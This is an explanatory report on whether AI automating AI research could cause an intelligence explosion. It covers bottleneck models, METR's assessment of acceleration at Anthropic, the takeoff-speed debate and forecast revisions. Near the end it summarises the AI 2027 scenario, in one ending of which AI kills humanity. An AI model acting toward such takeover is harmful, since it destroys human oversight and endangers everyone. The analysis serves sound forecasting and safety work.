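In mathematics and programming, developers have found a partial substitute for human-written data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. This produces new training data as long as developers can supply problems and pay for the computing. The same method suits much of AI research, because an AI agent can change training code, run it and see whether the new version learns faster. Progress in biology may have to wait for physical experiments, which are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

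A data shortage might narrow the range of abilities the loop produces more than it slows the loop. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that outperforms people at everything, since current training methods could stall on tasks where nobody can score the answers clearly. This problem also affects AI research to some extent, because there is plenty of data on writing code but much less on judging which research question deserves the next month of work.

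Forethought looked for data problems that might stop an intelligence explosion and found two that would at least slow it. Until now, developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts to demonstrate tasks, and building exercises from software that people wrote. These methods rely on people who are better than the models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thinking and therefore more computing power.

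The other problem is a lack of training data on new methods. Models learned how the transformer works from millions of explanations, discussions and programs, not from the paper that introduced it. No such material will exist for a successor when AI invents it. Current models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so they could match human researchers on established techniques but fall behind on techniques the models invented themselves.

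Forethought replies that these delays recur at every stage, so they lengthen all the steps without changing whether each one is shorter than the last. For example, if three successive improvements that would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months each took 50% longer, they would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress would still accelerate.

The argument holds only if the extra time stays a roughly constant percentage of each step. If it rose from 50% to 100% and then to 167%, all three steps would take 12 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant percentage but has not measured it. Some indirect evidence suggests the effect is small. Training data in several fields is already close to the level of the best human experts, and if progress in those fields has not slowed, passing that level may not matter much.

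### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work that must be done in sequence, and AI eliminates 90 of those days. If the other ten are unchanged, the project takes ten days. Research is then ten times as fast, and making AI better at the automated steps can't speed it up any further.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast, then

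overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As *S* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A company whose AI speeds up 90% of the work a hundredfold gains little by making the AI even faster. It would gain much more by automating part of the remaining 10%.

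The table varies how much of the work AI does and how well. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), adds a third factor, which is how strongly the unautomated tasks constrain the rest. Amdahl's law assumes the strongest constraint, in which nothing can make up for a slow step. In practice, a company can move its staff onto the tasks that only they can do, and abundant work of one kind can partly replace scarce work of another. For example, thousands of cheap simulations might save a scientist some of the work of choosing a single expensive test.

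Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research capacity that includes both effects. With unlimited AI labour on a share α of the tasks, capacity can grow at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If α is 90% and tasks cannot replace each other at all, the ceiling is tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, so that tasks are still complements but less rigidly, it is a hundredfold. Nobody has measured σ for tasks within AI research, so the same degree of automation is compatible with very different ceilings.

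The maximum speed-up also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Under Amdahl's law, it doubles when AI goes from doing 90% of the work to 95%, and reaches a hundredfold at 99%. An explosion could therefore continue despite its bottlenecks if automation spread quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and three economists in which this happens, though the model covers automating both software and hardware research. They also note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult. Debugging research code may be one. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed at some problems from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

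Takeoff would still not be slow if AI research were permanently limited to ten times its human pace. Ord observes that at a constant ten times that pace, each year would bring a decade of progress. That alone would create many of the dangers of a fast takeoff.

### The time each round takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, so the researchers get better at the same moment as the software. A real company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test the system and deploy it. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and shows that whether progress can approach infinity at a finite date depends on it.

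For that to happen, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a limited period, as they do in the example of ever-faster computers, where each round takes half as long as the one before. But rounds can shrink towards zero too slowly to fit. If each round takes six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on), the total time grows without limit.

If generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date, so *A* is still finite on that date, no matter how much each round achieves. But *A* can grow faster than any exponential. For example, if every round takes three months and squares *A*, which starts at 2, then *A* is 65,536 after one year and about 10⁷⁷ after two.

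The same can happen in a continuous model. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of log *A*, which keeps rising as *A* rises. *A* therefore overtakes any quantity that grows at a constant rate. The solution, from a starting value A₀, is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

which is finite at every moment. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. With dA/dt = A² and the same starting value, it would already have reached infinity after half a unit.

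The equation could hold if sharing results had weak benefits, so that each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord considers that a narrow possibility. But once rounds take time, a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. The worked example reaches infinity after 19 months because it treats the loop as instantaneous.

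The minimum length of a round therefore matters a lot, and it depends on the kind of improvement. In seconds, an AI agent can rewrite the program that manages its tools and prompts. Better methods for a model's main training take months, and new chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

If each round improves *A* by a fixed percentage, Ord expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than today's, and eventually level off as the system approaches some ceiling. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with a model that includes a delay between an improvement and its use in research. In this model, a small gain cannot grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, however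 much research a company does, where R is the ratio of feedback to rising difficulty. With an R of 2 and a six-month cycle, a small gain at most doubles every six months. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

### Training runs that last for months

Training a leading model from scratch takes three months or more, an important part of the time needed to produce each new generation. According to Epoch AI, these runs have grown longer by about 40% a year since 2020. Epoch also says that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers should reach that limit around 2027.

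When training becomes twice as efficient, a company normally trains a better model. It could instead shorten its training runs, training an equally good model in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow acceleration. On its central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the length of training runs would take one more doubling, so acceleration would need six doublings instead of five and take about 20% longer. In a very fast takeoff, where one doubling of software was enough to double the pace, the extra doubling would matter much more, because the company would need two instead of one.

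This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for some time when full automation arrives. Forethought also built a simple model in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in that model, where infinity stands in for some unknown real limit.

| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
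|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If each training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, partly because it uses half the computing power that would otherwise go into research. An explosion in under ten months then requires extreme assumptions. In the previous section's worked example, it takes about 2.6 doublings to double the pace, so the example falls between the last two rows.

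Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its calculation leaves out the main way around the problem, which is to improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Developers can do this with further training or better tools, or by making the model cheaper to run. Nobody knows how far such improvements can go. The calculation also assumes that a company can always finish a training run sooner by spreading it across more chips. If that assumption is wrong, the delay would be much longer.

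### How many researchers can work at once

Adding researchers shortens a round only if they can divide up the work. Doubling a factory's machines and workers at least doubles its output, because the new ones can do the same work as the old ones. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because discovering the same algorithm twice is no better than discovering it once.

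The growth model allows for duplicated effort through λ, but it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

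Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research a field can usefully do at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include accurate simulators and systems for managing teams of AI agents. The ceiling is finite in AI research for two reasons. First, experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not shorten any one of them. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

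Progress after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual model holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology advances, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

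In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. Past data help little in estimating the missing number if, as Trammell thinks, research has usually been short of researchers rather than ways to use them.

AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything that earlier copies knew, and they can share code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell expects this to sharply raise the ceiling on what parallel research can achieve, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. They may also make each AI researcher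 smarter, which would speed up research without more parallel work.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat work others had already done. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point can move.

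## How strongly AI speeds up AI research today

The speed of a takeoff depends on how much more research gets done each time the AI improves. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this for their own staff, and METR ran surveys, controlled trials and an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. The estimates range from a few percent to twelvefold, mostly because they measure different things, such as lines of code, an employee's sense of productivity or the progress of a whole company. These measures can differ widely even when all three are accurate.

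### Code, agents and experiments

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Their share had been in the low single digits in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the models edit and run programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the amount of code merged per engineer per day was eight times its 2024 level, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

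A count of lines ignores quality, and when code takes little effort to write, people ask for programs they wouldn't have thought worth writing by hand. Even if every line is as useful as before, total research effort grows much less than the amount of code. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, they work 1.8 times as fast overall. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the company's total research effort rises by only 21%.

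Some of Anthropic's other figures measure work closer to research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a model can time each attempt at such a task and keep whatever runs faster, and few research problems have results that are so easy to measure.

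Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of research work its models did from a high-level prompt had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. Of the company's figures, this one comes closest to measuring the automation in the growth model, though a person still writes the prompt.

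OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. In January, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. Before June, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

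That ratio measures running time, and an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had far more computing power by then, which may explain the increase. A smaller sign of AI's effect is that researchers ask each other for less technical help. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has ended its office hours for troubleshooting. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these figures.

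### Trials and surveys

METR's controlled trials compare how long software developers take to complete tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial (METR, 2026), developers who had also taken part in the first one needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. Newly recruited developers needed 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

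METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that the trial could have missed much of the gain. The trial requires developers to do some of their work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are the least willing to do that, and they withhold the tasks on which it would help most, so the trial becomes harder to run as the tools become more useful.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The median for speed was 3 times. METR expects speed to overstate value, since someone who can make charts three times as fast may just make more charts. When the question was worded the same way for each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March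 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 figure is a reason for caution, because METR's trial from about that time measured a slowdown, though in a different group of people.

Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers, reporting in April 2026 that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic could do equally well without AI if its technical employees fit four hours of work into every hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Redwood considers a gain of that size very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

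By October, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They had reported half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

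### Longer tasks, and the ones that still fail

METR's time horizons don't rely on self-reports. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Understanding AI reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The table shows later models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Its values come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. METR's page had listed no updates since May.

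| Model | Release | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

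Measured progress depends heavily on the success rate chosen. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by less than half. A research project needs many steps to go right. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, a model with a 50% chance at each task finishes the project without help about 3% of the time, while a model with an 80% chance at each finishes it about 33% of the time.

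People therefore step in. According to OpenAI's records, its agents succeeded at more of the researchers' tasks in July than in January, at most levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of what the agents write, though a plan also takes fewer words than a program.

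Models are strongest on tasks where progress can be measured with a number. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging, which requires first working out what went wrong. Even on optimisation, an agent working alone may soon run into diminishing returns, once it has found the improvements that are easy for it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

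### METR's investigation of Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research as a whole, new models should be improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for this effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

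The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

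The case for a lasting change of pace depends heavily on a few models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's own estimate had been 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR identified three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone would also fit progress that jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

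METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none of these explains why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

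The effect could look bigger than it is because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A new kind of model can also make benchmark scores rise faster even if people do all the research, and there is a precedent for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

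Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace as a warning threshold. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but below that level. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Plausible values range from 1.3 to 3, so an estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the pace has doubled.

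### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Anthropic could double its pace without having a self-sustaining loop, because it keeps adding chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask what AI would achieve if those additions stopped. In their model, progress keeps accelerating if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

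Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff and computing power have both grown at about that rate. The return to research, called *r* in the earlier sections, is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The last elasticity describes how much a more efficient algorithm improves the model. Across many models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) is associated with a rise of roughly 6.5 points on the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

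That leaves the middle elasticity, the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. Nobody has measured it directly, but it is easy to find the value at which the product reaches 1:

1 × 0.154 × 6.5 = 1

One more point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

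For a rough estimate of the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at the time had not clearly shown any gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff had meanwhile reported their fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

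The loop is a little over half as strong as the threshold requires, even when estimated from a survey result that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

The answer also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for all stages of development combined. The table shows the strength of the loop for different combinations, assuming research effort still triples each year.

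| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop is above 1 only when the two most generous figures are combined. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers, it stays well below 1 in every case.

But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the doubling in productivity that Anthropic employees reported in Slack polls came with an improvement of less than 4.5 points, the polls would imply that the loop has crossed the threshold. This assumes that a gain in each employee's productivity produces an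 equal gain in research. If labour has a weight of only one third, the improvement would have to be less than 1.5 points.

### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

The writer Ramez Naam starts from the same model in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

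The equation gives Naam's range if the middle elasticity comes from spending instead of from a staff survey. Cunningham and colleagues describe this second method but do not use it for their 9%. If a company spends its money sensibly and 10% of its research budget goes on running AI, then 1% more AI labour adds about 0.1% to its research. Older estimates suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much as 15 to 30% more AI labour. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 to 3% more research per point:

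1 × 0.015 × 6.5 ≈ 0.10

1 × 0.03 × 6.5 ≈ 0.20

A loop of this strength is 5 to 10 times too weak to reach the threshold. The company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach it.

The 10% is only an illustration, because no company publishes the real share, which can change quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10%. A company still increasing its use this fast has probably not reached the point where its spending reflects what AI is worth to it. The spending method therefore probably underestimates the speedup for now, while the survey overestimates it.

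METR's result offers a rough check on both. A loop that cannot sustain itself still amplifies progress from other sources, because each gain produces a smaller one, which produces a smaller one again. If *s* is the strength of the loop, the total effect is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

With a strength of 0.56, progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, compared with only 1.1 to 1.25 times at Naam's 0.1 to 0.2. METR's central guesses are that Anthropic is moving at 2 times its old pace with AI and would be moving at about 1.2 times without it. That is a ratio of 1.7, which corresponds to a strength of 0.4. The true value could be higher if the pace is still rising, or lower because some of the gain came from employees adopting AI and from the company giving agents more chips, and neither can keep growing that fast for long.

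So the evidence from Anthropic suggests a loop stronger than Naam's but still too weak to sustain itself. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and argued against an explosion partly because no acceleration was visible. That argument is now weaker, but his others are more about the future than the present. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises them: AI can still automate only short stretches of research, each gain in ability should speed up research less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power.

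The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose reply Noahpinion also quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He expects a similar jump in AI research, from the same combination of persistence and skill. The comparison is weaker for ideas that a laboratory can test only in a large training run than for problems that an agent can attempt thousands of times with little compute.

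METR looked for obstacles of this kind in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

### The data that only companies hold

Better estimates would need data that only laboratories have. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how much compute went into models trained since 2024, which is needed to tell how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how research budgets are divided between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI now produces. They found no public data on spending on running AI, which is needed to choose between the two estimates above.

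Some of the missing evidence would require experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to its teams and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive with people but cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

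More data might not end the dispute, because people with different assumptions about how research works can interpret the same figures differently. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, describes a workshop on automated AI research. The experts there disagreed about how far automation would go, partly because they held different assumptions of this kind.

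At Anthropic, too, METR's staff and the company's own researchers were unsure how to interpret what they saw. The public can't judge for itself, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

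## When a takeoff might begin and how long it might last

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, the best-known group of takeoff forecasters moved its dates one to three years earlier. Some of its members had been moving their dates later at the start of 2026. Forecasts shift this much because they depend on a few quantities that nobody can measure well, such as how much AI already speeds up research and how good it must become to replace human researchers. People have also disagreed for longer about whether AI will reach that level gradually or in one jump.

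### The dispute over a sudden jump

In their 2008 debate, Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did, with inventors building on each other's work for decades and no single turning point. Yudkowsky expected the step from human-like AI to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains. As Astral Codex Ten points out, machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, and Christiano became the main defender of the gradual view.

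Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it releases 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. A tiny change in design can therefore produce a huge change in the result. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come first, and will already have sped up research by the time AI that is great at it arrives.

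The formula for a loop's total effect from the previous section, 1/(1 − *s*), is consistent with both views. A loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress, one of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and one of 0.99 by a hundred. People would therefore see progress speed up before the loop reached the threshold, but most of the speed-up would come when it was already very close.

How long that warning lasts depends on how quickly the loop gets stronger. Christiano has years in mind. Yudkowsky answers that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building crude AI, which is an instant on the timescale of evolution. By analogy, he suggests, mediocre self-improvement might come only a month before the powerful kind.

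Events since 2022 have mostly fitted Christiano's description. At Anthropic, AI was speeding up the people who did the most important research when it could not yet do that research on its own. Weaker AI has also been valuable. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Yudkowsky had expected regulation to keep many useful but imperfect systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market until it was too late for them to matter, but regulation did not hold back coding agents in this way.

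Steady progress so far cannot refute Yudkowsky, because he also expects steady progress until the jump. A smooth trend can also hide an abrupt change in the effects people care about. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Christiano correctly predicted the shape of progress but underestimated its speed. In an earlier interview, *Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel called Christiano's timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 "relatively modest". By November 2026, Christiano saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying things had "moved way faster than I anticipated".

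A takeoff that soon could fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and world output has grown far more slowly, so it will not have doubled in any four-year period by the end of 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then and output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would count as fast. Even while arguing against Yudkowsky, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

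### Davidson's simulation

Both sides of that dispute relied heavily on analogies, which are easy to find for either conclusion. Davidson's 2023 report instead simulated the growth of chips, software, investment and automation. Astral Codex Ten goes through the report's main inputs.

Davidson's central guess was that training an AI that can do all cognitive work would need roughly 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of it, but the estimates ranged from ten times to a billion times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Davidson expected it to for a while, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross without any help from AI. With AI speeding up research on software and chips, the central estimate was about three years. Superintelligence would follow in another 1 to 12 months.

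The last step is so short because the AI workforce would be so large. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. If improvements are a hundred times harder to find by the time AGI arrives, the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. A company that used a tenth of its training chips to run AGI could have 100 million AI researchers. Dividing the work evenly among them gives about two weeks for that doubling, while Davidson's rough figure is a month.

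Davidson allowed for bottlenecks by assuming an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, which means that the tasks AI cannot do limit the benefit of the tasks it can do. Some kind of explosion still happened under most settings, but not when extra researchers added almost nothing, when bottlenecks were close to absolute, or under a preset that made many inputs more conservative at once.

The predicted date of AGI was much less stable than the shape of the takeoff, and it depended most on how much compute AGI would need. The central scenario reached AGI in 2043 and had investors realising the importance of AI around 2034, a date that already looked far too late in 2023. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters adjust their inputs until the result looks sensible, which in practice means close to the currently fashionable date. The estimate of takeoff speed may be less affected, since there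 was no fashionable number for it.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed story of how a takeoff might go. In the story, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows. In one ending, AI has killed humanity by mid-2030.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The scenario kept the earlier date because he still considered 2027 the single most likely year, though many readers took it as the forecasters' best estimate. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, although the group's model gave December 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to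 come true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

The difference between a scenario and a median caused confusion in early 2026, when the group released a new model with later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to such reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* by showing that their medians had moved gradually.

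The AI Futures Model estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. AI counts as an *automated coder* when the leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a *superhuman AI researcher* when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, a demanding version of AGI, is better than the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

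The table shows the medians for which the group has given both an old and a new date.

| Forecast | Revised in | Old median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder, Lifland | April 2026 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | November 2026 | About the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland | November 2026 | About 2030 | 2027 |

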